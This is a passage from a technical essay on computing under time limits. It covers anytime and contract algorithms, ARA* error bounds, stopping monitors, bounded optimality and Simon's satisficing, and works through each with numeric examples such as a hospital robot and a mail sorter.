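If the growth factor ever stays the same or rises from one step to the next, let $x$ be the earlier value. Then $x \le P_k$, so $r \ge x^2/(x-1)$. If the growth factor instead falls at every step, it approaches a limit, and the same inequality holds with $x$ as the limit. The limit can't be 1, because $x^2 \le r(x-1)$ would then become $1 \le 0$. Since $x^2 - 4(x-1) = (x-2)^2 \ge 0$, the fraction is at least 4 for every $x > 1$, so $r \ge 4$ in both cases. The fraction is smallest at $x = 2$, which is why doubling is the right choice.

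With $m$ processors that take contracts in turn, the best possible ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m},$$

or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* extends the analysis to several problems that share several processors.

The lower bound of four assumes that the scheduler knows nothing about when the interruption will come and that every contract starts from scratch. An algorithm that reuses work from its earlier contracts can do better.

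### Dividing time among modules

A robot usually runs several algorithms in sequence, such as perception followed by planning. Even if each algorithm is interruptible, the sequence isn't, because it has no route to return while perception is still running. Zilberstein, building on joint work with Russell, therefore treats the whole sequence as one contract algorithm and divides the time among its steps in advance. The doubling schedule can then make the sequence interruptible.

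In the simplest case there are two modules with profiles $1 - e^{-\lambda_1 t}$ and $1 - e^{-\lambda_2 t}$, and the quality of the final result is the sum of the two. If the total time is $t$, the best share for the first module is

$$x = \frac{\ln\lambda_1 - \ln\lambda_2 + \lambda_2 t}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}.$$

At this point an extra moment would add the same amount of quality to either module. Suppose perception improves quickly, with $\lambda_1 = 0.3$ per millisecond, planning slowly, with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, and they share 30 milliseconds. Perception should get 10.2 milliseconds and planning 19.8, for a total quality of 1.82. The cruder rule of splitting the time equally would give 1.77, which is only slightly worse in this example.

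Adding the qualities is convenient but odd for a chain, where each step depends on the one before. A robot that plans very well but has made no map would still get a total quality of nearly 1. If the total time is below 3.7 milliseconds, the formula gives perception more time than is available, so the best allocation is to spend all the time on perception and none on finding a route.

For larger systems, choosing the best division of time is NP-complete, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. Zilberstein's local compilation works out the best profile of each module from the profiles of the modules that feed it. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the program. The result is optimal if better inputs always give better outputs, each module has a limited number of inputs, and no two modules use the same intermediate result. The last condition is restrictive, since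 a hospital robot, for example, may well use one map both to choose its route and to set its speed. Zilberstein developed approximate methods for such cases, but they don't guarantee the best division.

### Deciding when to stop

If nothing interrupts the algorithm, the robot has to decide when to stop computing and act. Let $U(q,t)$ be the utility of acting at time $t$ on an answer of quality $q$. The simplest approach is to use the profile, before starting, to choose the running time with the highest expected utility. This works when the algorithm's progress is predictable. When it isn't, a monitor can check the current answer from time to time and decide whether to continue.

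The monitor can let the algorithm continue as long as one more time step has a positive expected gain. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if checking takes negligible time and if the expected gain from another step never becomes positive again once it has stopped being positive. The second condition holds when improvements get smaller as quality rises and each step of delay lowers the result's value by at least as much as the one before.

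The one-step rule, which stops planning when the expected gain from the next millisecond is smaller than the loss from delay, fails when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the planner has a route of quality 0.6, and each millisecond of delay subtracts 0.02 from the route's overall value. The next two milliseconds of planning will not improve the route, but the third has a 50% chance of raising its quality to 0.9. The rule compares a gain of zero with a loss of 0.02 and stops. Continuing for all three milliseconds would raise the expected quality by 0.15, with a loss of only 0.06 from delay.

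To look further ahead, Hansen and Zilberstein compute the value $V(q,t)$ of having an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$, assuming that the monitor makes the best decisions from then on:

$$V(q,t) = \max\left\{U(q,t),\; \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\, V(q', t+\Delta t)\right\}.$$

The monitor can either stop or continue for one step. It has to stop at the last permitted time, so a program can work out the values backwards from there. The program does this before the robot is switched on, so the robot only has to look up "stop" or "continue" in a table.

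The table depends on a profile of how the algorithm progresses, and good profiles take a lot of work to compile. Engineers often have to solve more than a thousand problems to completion, and must repeat the work whenever they change the algorithm. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) proposes instead fitting a curve to the algorithm's progress on the current problem and extrapolating from it. The paper tests this on tours of 50 to 90 cities, with 50 problems of each size. Monitors that looked several steps ahead lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the achievable utility with the fitted curve and 1.8% to 3.7% with a profile compiled beforehand. Monitors that looked only one step ahead lost 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with the compiled profile. So looking further ahead mattered far more than the source of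 the prediction. A fitted curve still can't predict a jump that nothing in the run so far suggests.

### When plans expire during the search

A utility function that falls with time penalizes delay, but delay can also remove options, since the robot can turn into a side corridor only until it has passed the entrance. Shahaf Shperberg and colleagues have modeled a planner with several partial plans, each of which needs an uncertain amount of further work and expires at an uncertain time. The planner must divide its processing time to maximize the chance of completing some plan before it expires. Dividing the time equally can fail. If two partial routes each need 10 more milliseconds and both expire in 15, working on them equally finishes neither. Elboher and colleagues extended the model to agents that begin to act before they have a complete plan. This can save time, but once the robot has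 turned into the side corridor, the work it did on routes straight ahead may be useless.

In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) instead compute the best plan for every possible starting time. Their example is a food delivery robot that can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road. A freight train blocks the shorter road from 3:20 to 3:40, and the robot doesn't know when the cook will finish. Before 3:20, it should take the short road. Between 3:20 and 3:30, it should take the long one. From 3:30 to 3:40, it should wait for the train to pass and then take the short road, arriving at 3:50.

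Thomas and colleagues prove that if each location and each move is simply safe or unsafe at any given time, the representation of the plans grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, whereas the number of plans can explode in networks where travel times vary freely. In their experiments on difficult problems, replanning agents often failed, while an agent with the full set of plans could look up the right one at once. The method assumes that the robot knows every future movement of every obstacle, which is more reasonable for freight trains than for people.

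### Answers that carry their own error bound

Some algorithms can compute a limit on their own error, whereas a profile from past runs can't show how good the current answer is. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun's _ARA*_ describes one for finding paths, which builds on A*, a standard search method. For each location $s$ that A* has reached, it records the cost $g(s)$ of the best path there so far and adds an estimate $h(s)$ of the remaining cost that is never too high, such as the straight-line distance. It always picks the open location with the smallest total and examines its neighbors. When it picks the goal, it has found a cheapest path.

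If A* multiplies the estimate by a factor $\varepsilon > 1$, it favors locations close to the goal and usually finds a path much sooner. The path may no longer be the cheapest, but it costs at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. To see why, let $C$ be the cost of the cheapest path. Until the search ends, the open list contains some location $s$ on that path for which $g(s)$ is already as low as possible. Since $h(s)$ is never too high,

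$$g(s) + \varepsilon h(s) \le \varepsilon\,(g(s) + h(s)) \le \varepsilon C.$$

The remaining cost at the goal is zero, so the goal's total is the cost of the path to it. A* picks the goal only when no other total is smaller, so that cost is at most $\varepsilon C$.

ARA* runs this search with a large $\varepsilon$, then repeats it with smaller values until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1. It keeps the results of earlier searches and reexamines only the locations that a change in cost affects.

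Suppose the robot can reach a ward through junction A or junction B. Getting to A costs 4 and the rest of that route costs 6, while getting to B costs 8 and the rest costs 4. The estimates of the remaining costs are exact. With $\varepsilon = 2.5$, the totals are $4 + 15 = 19$ for A and $8 + 10 = 18$ for B, so the search goes through B, finds a path of cost 12 and stops. The general guarantee is that this cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum. But A is still on the open list with $g + h = 10$, and any path the search has missed must cost at least that much. The path found therefore costs at most $12/10 = 1.2$ times the optimum, and ARA* reports this tighter bound. When $\varepsilon$ falls to 1, the total for A is 10, so the search examines A and finds the cheapest path.

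ARA* saves a lot of work by reusing its earlier searches. On a small grid with $\varepsilon$ set to 2.5, 1.5 and then 1, it examined 13, 1 and 9 cells, or 23 in total. Restarting A* for each value required examining 48 cells, and searching directly for the optimal path required 20.

Likhachev and colleagues also tested ARA* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and over three billion states. ARA* found a first plan with $\varepsilon = 3$ in about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the optimal plan ran out of memory. In a harder version, where moving some joints was penalized more than moving others, ARA* took 11.7 seconds to guarantee a plan within 4.5 times the optimum, while repeated A* searches took 27.4 minutes to reach the same bound. For an outdoor robot with over 20 million states, ARA* found its first plan in 0.56 seconds, while an ordinary search took 11.2 seconds to find the optimal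 one.

These bounds can be too loose to be useful. After 90 seconds on an arm with 20 joints, ARA* could guarantee only that its plan cost at most 14.9 times the optimum. The plan may have been much better, but nobody could tell from the bound. A bound on cost also doesn't ensure that a plan is safe. The outdoor robot's map gave a high cost to cells near obstacles. If the best path costs 100, a path within a factor of 2.5 may cost 250, and the extra 150 may come from driving too close to obstacles.

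The error bound also does not limit the wait for the first plan. ARA* examines each state at most once in its first search, which does limit the wait, but with three billion states the limit is very long. *Anytime versus Real-time Heuristic Search for On-line Planning*, by Cserna, Bogochow and colleagues, compares ARA* with real-time search, which looks ahead for a fixed time and then commits to one or more steps. In almost all the simulations, agents with real-time search reached the goal sooner, although ARA* found shorter paths. But when the simulated robot had momentum, real-time search sometimes made it speed up toward the goal until it could no longer brake before an obstacle.

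*AOC-CBS* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) extends an exact method for planning the routes of a fleet of robots, which returns nothing until it has found the best set of routes for all of them. It adds procedures that look for good but imperfect solutions in the meantime, and the planner reports the best one with an upper limit on how far it is from the optimum. In preliminary experiments, this extended the method from tens of robots to hundreds, if users accepted a solution that might not be optimal. The planner is guaranteed to find the optimum eventually, but here too the error bound is available only once it has a first solution.

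### Where the promises break

A performance profile describes only the conditions under which it was measured. Suppose the planner finds a route in time in every quiet corridor and in half of the crowded ones. It fails 1% of the time on test recordings in which 2% of corridors are crowded, but 15% of the time on a ward where 30% are crowded, even with the same code and processor. A profile with separate curves for quiet and crowded corridors would still be accurate on the ward if crowding were the only relevant difference from the test. It might be inaccurate if the ward also had glass doors that confused the sensors.

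Even when measured on the right problems, a good average can hide cases where an algorithm returns no answer. If a missing route counts as zero, a planner that returns a route of quality 0.95 on 98% of inputs and nothing on the rest averages 0.93, which is higher than a planner that always returns a route of quality 0.9. But if the first planner runs every 50 milliseconds, or 72,000 times an hour, it leaves the robot without a new route 1,440 times an hour.

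The factor of four doesn't help with such inputs, because it compares the interruptible algorithm only with the contract algorithm inside it. If the contract algorithm fails to find a route in a particular corridor, longer contracts may never produce one. A requirement for an anytime planner therefore needs a separate limit on how often it may have no answer by a given time.

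## Requiring the best program the machine can run

Even when no program can always find the best action in time, some program must do at least as well as every other on the same machine. AI researchers call such a program boundedly optimal. Horvitz (2013, originally from 1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, listed bounded optimality as one of three desirable properties for systems that have to act before they finish reasoning. The other two are that the result should become more valuable with more computing time, and that its value should fall gradually when time runs short.

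Horvitz's example is a computer that monitors a patient with breathing trouble and must estimate the probability of some condition before choosing a costly treatment. One method, random simulation, gives a more precise estimate in the long run. Another ignores the less important links between diseases and symptoms, and improves faster at first. Simulation is better if the patient can wait, but the cruder method is better if the patient's oxygen starts to fall. In the most urgent cases, a stored rule that needs almost no computation is better than either.

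In this version the system chooses among methods while it runs. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Do the right thing*, proposed to judge a program by its behavior over time on a finite machine, instead of judging single decisions. Russell and Subramanian then gave the formal definition. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on it, averaged over the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal agent runs

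$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

This standard differs from perfect rationality only in that it maximizes over programs instead of agent functions. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score in tournament chess, though nobody knows which. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) calls the standard "attainable by its very definition".

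Judging programs instead of individual actions can change which behavior counts as best. With unlimited computation, the best policy picks the best action in every state. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, a forum post, argues that the best policy can differ from this when computation uses limited resources. Suppose a robot passes 100 junctions a day, left is the faster turn at 90 of them, and a wrong turn adds 10 seconds. Always turning left wastes 100 seconds a day. Working out the right turn takes 3 seconds per junction, or 300 seconds a day, so always turning left is the better program even though it takes the slower turn at ten junctions.

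Computational limits can also change what the best behavior is. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to betray each other every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that simple machines with limited memory have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, if the number of states in each machine is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

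### Constructing a program that is provably best

Russell and Subramanian restrict both the task and the programs so that they can prove a program is the best one. The task consists of separate episodes, each ending in one action. A program is a sequence of decision procedures that each recommend an action. Procedure $i$ has a running time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, which is the expected utility of its recommendation if the agent could act on it at once. The machine runs the procedures in order. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, it acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

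If the deadline is fixed, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second of running time lowers the value of the result by $c$, it is the single procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$, where $q_i$ is the procedure's quality and $t_i$ is its running time. Running anything else first would only use up time. The paper's example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the second procedure is best. If each second instead lowers the value by 0.05, the third is best, at $0.7 - 0.35 = 0.35$.

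A random deadline can make it worthwhile to run several procedures, provided that the agent gets a warning and can still act on its best answer so far. Let $T_i = t_1 + \dots + t_i$ be the time when procedure $i$ finishes, $Q_i$ the highest quality among the first $i$ procedures, and $P_d(t)$ the probability that the deadline comes by time $t$. A sequence $s$ of $m$ procedures is worth

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\right] Q_i,$$

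where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1. Each bracket is the probability that the deadline falls after procedure $i$ finishes and before the next one does. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Run in sequence, the three procedures finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so

$$V = (0.7 - 0.2) \cdot 0.2 + (1 - 0.7) \cdot 0.5 + (1 - 1) \cdot 0.7 = 0.25.$$

The third procedure never finishes in time, so it adds nothing. Running the quick procedure first gives an answer if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, but delays the better answer from 5 seconds to 7. Here the gain and the loss cancel out, so running both is worth 0.25, the same as running the second procedure alone. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it first would raise the total to 0.30.

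With many procedures, the designer needs an efficient way to find the best sequence. Russell and Subramanian prove that some best sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. In such a sequence, each procedure adds its improvement over the one before, multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time:

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (q_i - q_{i-1})\left(1 - P_d(T_i)\right), \qquad q_0 = 0.$$

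A program can therefore fill in a table of the best value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$, building each entry from shorter sequences. For $n$ procedures with a total running time of $L$, this takes about $n^2 L$ steps. With 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check about a trillion subsets.

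### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random times. The machine must deal with each one before the next arrives, and that arrival serves as the warning. The machine earns 1 for a correctly sorted letter and 0 for a missorted one. It can also reject a letter without spending any time on it, which is at least as good as missorting it.

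The candidates were 40 hypothetical neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds has an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% at one second, 93% at three and over 99% at six. They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One was to use the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, and the other was to use a network that finishes before the next letter arrives 90% of the time.

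The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better with the same computing power. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since a short network had usually produced an answer even if the next letter came early. In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and varied how irregular the gaps were. The sequence did about equally well throughout, and its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became less regular.

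The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, under which even short networks are fairly accurate. "Best" here means best among sequences of these 40 networks. A network that reused its early results to compute its later ones might beat all of them, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### When the procedures are learned

The construction assumes that the designer knows the quality of each procedure. If a learning algorithm produces the procedures from sample episodes, there are two sources of error. A learned procedure may be worse than the best one with the same running time, by at most $\varepsilon$, and the estimate of its quality may be off by at most $\varepsilon_q$. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program $l$ then satisfies

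$$V(l_{opt}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its procedures, so using procedures that are each at most $\varepsilon$ worse lowers the value by at most $\varepsilon$. The estimation error $\varepsilon_q$ counts twice because the estimates may underrate a good sequence and overrate a bad one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\varepsilon_q$ is 0.01, the program loses at most 0.02 + 2(0.01) = 0.04.

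The bound holds only with high probability, since the sample may be unrepresentative. Russell and Subramanian add up the chances of error over the procedures in the best sequence. Adding them up over all the candidates is safer, because a bad estimate of any one could mislead the designer. For 40 networks, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a bad estimate, the total is at most 0.4%. By a standard statistical bound, estimating qualities this reliably to within 0.01 takes about 50,000 letters. The letters must also come from the same distribution as those the machine will sort later, and the designer must already know the running times and how the gaps between letters vary.

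### Allowing a constant factor of speed

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster multiplication routine can make a different program the best one. Complexity theorists avoid this problem for ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar with asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a version of the machine that is $k$ times faster. Program $l$ has the property if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

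$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

So the program needs only a faster machine to match any other program's worst-case performance, at least in complex environments. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing more time because these programs determine when they stop. If the task is to solve a problem correctly and faster solutions are better, the programs with this property are exactly those whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor.

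This version also allows a universal program, which needs no information about the deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more time units in turn, following the doubling schedule for contract algorithms. In the example with three procedures, it runs nothing, then the first procedure twice, then the third. On a machine four times as fast, it produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Running the first two procedures in sequence on the original machine gives quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. If delay makes an answer less valuable but there is no deadline, someone must also specify the quality at which the universal program should stop.

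On the original machine, though, the universal program's third procedure would finish at 11 seconds, too late for any deadline, and the program's value would be 0.16 instead of 0.25. A constant-factor slowdown can therefore do much more harm than the term suggests. The hospital robot's five-second planner may well be asymptotically bounded-optimal with $k = 2$, but the robot still hits the nurse. The property is useful for choosing a design before choosing the hardware, but it is too weak a requirement for a finished robot.

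### The designer's search

Bounded optimality shifts optimization from the agent to its designer. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considers it the right goal but points out that finding the best program is usually intractable too.

Small changes to Russell and Subramanian's setting, where procedures have known running times and qualities, can make the designer's problem hard. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) notes that dividing processing time optimally is NP-hard in Shperberg and colleagues' model, where plans expire at uncertain times. If the expiry times are known, a table-filling method similar to Russell and Subramanian's solves the problem.

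One reply is that the designer has to search only once, on a much larger computer and without the time pressure of an approaching nurse. A planner that runs every 50 milliseconds makes about 630 million decisions a year, so even a month of computing comes to only about 4 milliseconds per decision. Das agrees that optimizing once makes more sense than optimizing at every decision. But if the designer stops before finding the best program, the robot fails the requirement.

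Das therefore suggests using the best known program for the problems the agent is likely to face. This is much easier to check, but it is a poor requirement by itself, because a robot that passes in March may fail in April if someone publishes a better planner.

He also points out that an agent with several tasks may have to do each one less well than an agent that could devote the whole machine to it. If the hospital robot's planner shares a processor with its speech recognition, the best overall program may leave the planner less time than it could use. So even if each supplier delivers the best possible module, the overall program may not be the best one the machine can run.

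### The assumed environments and machine

Bounded optimality depends on the distribution of environments, which the designer may get wrong. Suppose that the random deadlines in the example turn out to fall between 0 and 5 seconds, instead of between 0 and 10. The second procedure now never finishes in time, so running it alone is worth nothing, while running the first procedure before it is still worth 0.12. Under the designer's assumption, both programs were worth 0.25 and both were optimal. Das proposes testing agents on problems as realistic as possible, which helps only if the designer can foresee them. (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer have proposed a criterion that judges an agent over an endless series of decisions and does not require such a distribution.)

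The machine matters just as much. If the deadline is always at one second, none of the three procedures finishes, so every program is worth zero and all are bounded-optimal. If a robot's processor is too slow for a hospital corridor, even the best program it can run will still hit people. The specification must therefore also state how good the result has to be.

Comparing programs on one machine also reveals little about how they would perform on another. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) instead compares systems across a range of work budgets. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can reach, using no more work. This avoids choosing a single budget, but it often leaves two systems unranked, as when one chess engine plays better with little computation and the other plays better with a lot.

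### Showing that a program is the best

Proving that an agent is bounded-optimal requires an argument about every program the machine could run, whereas one better program is enough to prove that it isn't. Russell and Subramanian could make such an argument because their programs were sequences from a short list. For general programs, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that even improvements cannot always be recognized, because no check that always finishes can accept every change that makes a program better and reject all others. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it.

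The theorem applies to programs with no limit on running time. If the list of candidates is finite and the tests have limited length, a computer can run all the tests, and Moser and colleagues show that this finds an improvement in the test score whenever the list contains one. But they also construct a series of changes that each raise the test score while lowering the true score. The list may also be too long to test, since for an eight-megabyte machine it could have $2^{2^{26}}$ entries.

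It is often easier to show that a program is close to the best. An agent that knew each deadline in advance could always run the best procedure that would finish in time. With the three procedures and a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, it would earn

$$0.3 \cdot 0.2 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.37.$$

No sequence of these procedures can do better, because a sequence has to work without that information. The designer can therefore establish, without comparing any sequences, that a sequence worth 0.25 achieves at least two thirds of the optimum. Such a guarantee is more useful when the upper limit is closer to what programs can achieve.

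### Reasoning about how long to reason

Metalevel rationality failed as a requirement because choosing which computations to run also takes computation. Das describes this difficulty in the notation of the economist John Conlisk. If solving a problem $P$ takes computation, the agent should solve a larger problem $F(P)$ that accounts for the computation used in deliberation. But solving $F(P)$ takes computation too, which leads to $F(F(P))$ and so on. Horvitz had noted in 1987 that designers would have to limit this reasoning by experiment or rule of thumb to avoid an infinite regress.

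*Learning to select computations* (2017) models the first step, $F(P)$, as a Markov decision process about the agent's thinking. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations that change those beliefs, plus one action that ends deliberation. The agent's total reward is the reward from its final decision minus a penalty for the computations.

Solving this process exactly is rarely practical. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies it for agents that are solving Markov decision processes. If the original problem has a polynomial-time solver, so does the problem of when to stop planning, but the stopping problem takes appreciably longer to solve. The agent then has a third problem, which is how to divide its time between the first two. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm)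 shows that even dividing time among anytime algorithms that work on separate problems is NP-complete.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because $V$ already accounts for the time a program spends on everything, including deciding what to compute. A program that spends too long on that decision scores worse than one that follows a fixed rule, so the best program spends only as much time on it as improves its score, which may be none. Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor, for example, uses a precomputed table, so the robot itself may need to do little of this work.

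The designer still has to decide how long to search for a better program, and could in principle deliberate about that forever. But a budget or a delivery date will end the search, and the definition of the best program does not depend on when it ends. This regress is a serious objection to requiring agents to choose every computation optimally, but a much weaker objection to judging programs by their results.

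### Human minds as programs

Psychologists have applied the same definition to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out, a researcher specifies a person's goals, surroundings and mental limits, works out the best strategy within those limits, and compares it with what people do. The comparison may show that some systematic errors are side effects of using limited time and memory efficiently. The philosopher Thomas Icard has also worked on this approach. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models people who learn a sequence as searching for a program that reproduces it, with limits on both memory and search.

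It is unclear which of people's limits to treat as fixed. In *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, Musslick and Masís discuss why people can't follow two conversations at once, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. They suggest that using the same neural resources for all language makes it faster to learn, which may matter more than following two speakers. They also point out that people can change some of their limits by practicing. A robot can similarly change its limits by storing the routes it has worked out. Storing routes takes time at first but saves time later, so the best program for one day may differ from the best program for a year.

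The objection about the designer's search also applies to the claim that people don't have to find the best strategy themselves because evolution has supplied efficient ones. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) prove that the problem this leaves for evolution is intractable as well. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examined five interpretations of the claim that people merely behave "as if" they were optimizing, and concluded that none of them avoids the difficulty.

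Finding the best program is a bigger problem for psychologists than for engineers. A psychologist who claims that minds are optimal has to explain how they became so, whereas an engineer can use the best program as a yardstick without finding it. Settling for a program that is good enough does not by itself make the engineer's search easy. Rich and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a rival theory, in which evolution only has to supply a set of simple rules that work well enough.

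## Requiring a result that is good enough

A requirement can set a fixed level and accept every result that reaches it, instead of comparing an agent with the best possible program. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gives the example of a house seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Any offer at or above that price has a value of 1, and any lower offer has a value of 0. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this level without working out whether a later buyer would pay more.

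In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon called this satisficing and described a creature that wanders until it sees food, then eats it without comparing it with other food. If each spot has one chance in 10,000 of holding food, each step brings 1,000 new spots into view, and the creature can take 100 steps between meals, its chance of starving before the next meal is $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

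Chess players do something similar when they look for a good move instead of the best one. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal lines of play, but Simon had to examine fewer than 100.

### Every time, usually or on average

"The result must reach level $a$" can mean at least three things. If $Q$ is the quality of the result and $\delta$ is a small permitted chance of failure, the requirement could be any of these:

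$$\min Q \ge a, \qquad \Pr(Q \ge a) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] \ge a.$$

Simon's rule for uncertain outcomes, the strict version on the left, requires the agent to find an action for which every possible outcome is satisfactory. Such an action may not exist.

Suppose the hospital robot has time to examine ten routes and takes the best. Each route's quality is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that all ten fall below $a$ is $a^{10}$. The chosen route has an average quality of $10/11$, or about 0.91, and a 99% chance of reaching at least 0.63, but the only level it is certain to reach is 0. All three numbers are accurate descriptions of the robot's performance.

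A probability threshold and an average don't imply each other. A planner that returns a route of quality 0.81 on 95% of trips and nothing on the rest reaches 0.8 with 95% probability, but averages only 0.77. In the other direction, suppose quality never exceeds 1 and averages $\mu$. At best, the results that reach $a$ all score 1 and the others fall just short of $a$, so

$$\Pr(Q \ge a) \ge \frac{\mu - a}{1-a}.$$

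An average of 0.9 therefore guarantees only that half the results reach 0.8.

The average is a sensible measure for delivery times, where a quick trip can make up for a slow one, but much less so for a decision the agent faces once. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* suggests that in such cases the agent should aim to reach a certain level of satisfaction with high probability.

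### When a lower standard saves work

Simon compares satisficing with checking whether a linear program is feasible, which means finding any solution that satisfies all its inequalities. A minimum payoff is one more inequality, and once a solution satisfies it, there is no need to look for a better one. Machine-learning engineers often combine satisficing with optimizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of designers who make a classifier as accurate as possible while keeping false alarms and running time within fixed limits.

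But a threshold doesn't always make the problem easier. Suppose a solver could quickly answer "is there a plan of quality at least $a$?" for any $a$ between 0 and 1. By halving the range with each question, starting at 0.5, we could find the best achievable quality to within one millionth in 20 questions. So if finding the optimum is hard, answering the threshold question must also be hard for some levels. The EXP-complete planning problem that Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk describe is to decide whether any plan reaches the goal with a given probability, which is itself a threshold question.

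Accepting a result that is good enough saves time when the threshold is set so that many options meet it. If one route in five is good enough, a robot that tries routes at random needs five attempts on average. If one in 1,000 is good enough, it needs 1,000. If no route is good enough, the robot may search forever without learning that none meets the threshold.

### Satisficing and the cost of looking

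Many economists think that people who satisfice, or settle for less than the best, are still maximizing utility once you count the costs of search. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this view to George Stigler and Kenneth Arrow.

A simple example supports them. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. For an agent that could have $r$ now, the expected improvement from one more look is

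$$\int_r^1 (x-r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}.$$

This equals the cost of 0.02 when $r = 0.8$. The best policy is therefore to take the first offer above 0.8, as a satisficer with that aspiration level does. One offer in five qualifies, so the search takes five looks on average. The accepted offer averages 0.9 and the looks cost 0.1, for a net result of 0.8.

Simon had done the same calculation in an appendix to the 1955 paper. It derives the best acceptance price for the house and shows that this price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and waiting for later offers. This is why 0.8 appears twice in the example. But Simon points out that the seller needs almost complete information about the offers that will arrive in every later period to compute this price. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust.

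An observer with more information could work out that the agent is maximizing with search costs, but an agent that can't compute the right level can't use that description to decide what to do. If it first tried to estimate the distribution of offers, it would again face the regress of reasoning about how long to reason.

Fortunately, the level doesn't have to be exactly right:

| Level | Average number of looks | Average net result |
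|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.710 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 0.768 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.575 |

Setting the level 0.15 too low loses 0.032, and setting it 0.15 too high loses seven times as much, so a designer who is unsure should probably aim low.

An agent can also follow a version of Simon's advice. If it starts at 0.95 and lowers its level by 0.05 after every refusal, it nets about 0.76, without any probability calculations. Now suppose all offers lie between 0 and 0.5. An agent with a fixed level of 0.8 never accepts anything and pays for looks forever. The agent that lowers its level wastes ten looks, but eventually accepts an offer and nets 0.14. (The best possible policy would net 0.36.)

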